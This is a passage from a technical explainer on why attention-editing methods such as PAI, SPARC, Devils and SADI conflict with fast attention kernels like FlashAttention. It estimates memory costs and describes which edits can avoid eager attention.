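The second drawback depends on the software. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention process the row in blocks and never store the complete set of logits or weights. An edit that must inspect or change them usually needs the slower standard version, often called eager attention. Zhu and colleagues used this version to measure attention in their analysis. The switch hardly matters for a prompt of 600 tokens, where the weights of one layer with 32 heads take about 23 megabytes at two bytes per number. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, they take 6.4 gigabytes.

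The model needs that memory only while it reads the prompt. When it writes, each head computes one row of attention weights per token, and 10,000 weights in each of 32 heads take less than a megabyte. PAI edits only the latest token's row, so an implementation could read nearly all of the prompt with fast attention and use the slower version only for writing. An edit to the whole prompt would need the slower version for reading too.

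Some edits can avoid the slow version. A logit is the product of a query and a key, so multiplying a visual token's key by 1.2 multiplies its logit by 1.2 without access to the logits. Dividing the query by τ applies a temperature to the whole row, and the mask can add a constant to the logits if the fast program accepts a mask. SPARC similarly changes the stored value vectors, but it still has to read the attention weights in one layer to choose its patches.

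The absolute-value rule has no such shortcut, because whether it strengthens or weakens a logit depends on the sign of each query-key product. PAI, Devils and SADI all use absolute logits, so they would need a custom program that applies the rule inside each block. For Devils and SADI, that program would also have to combine logits across heads, which fast attention normally processes separately.
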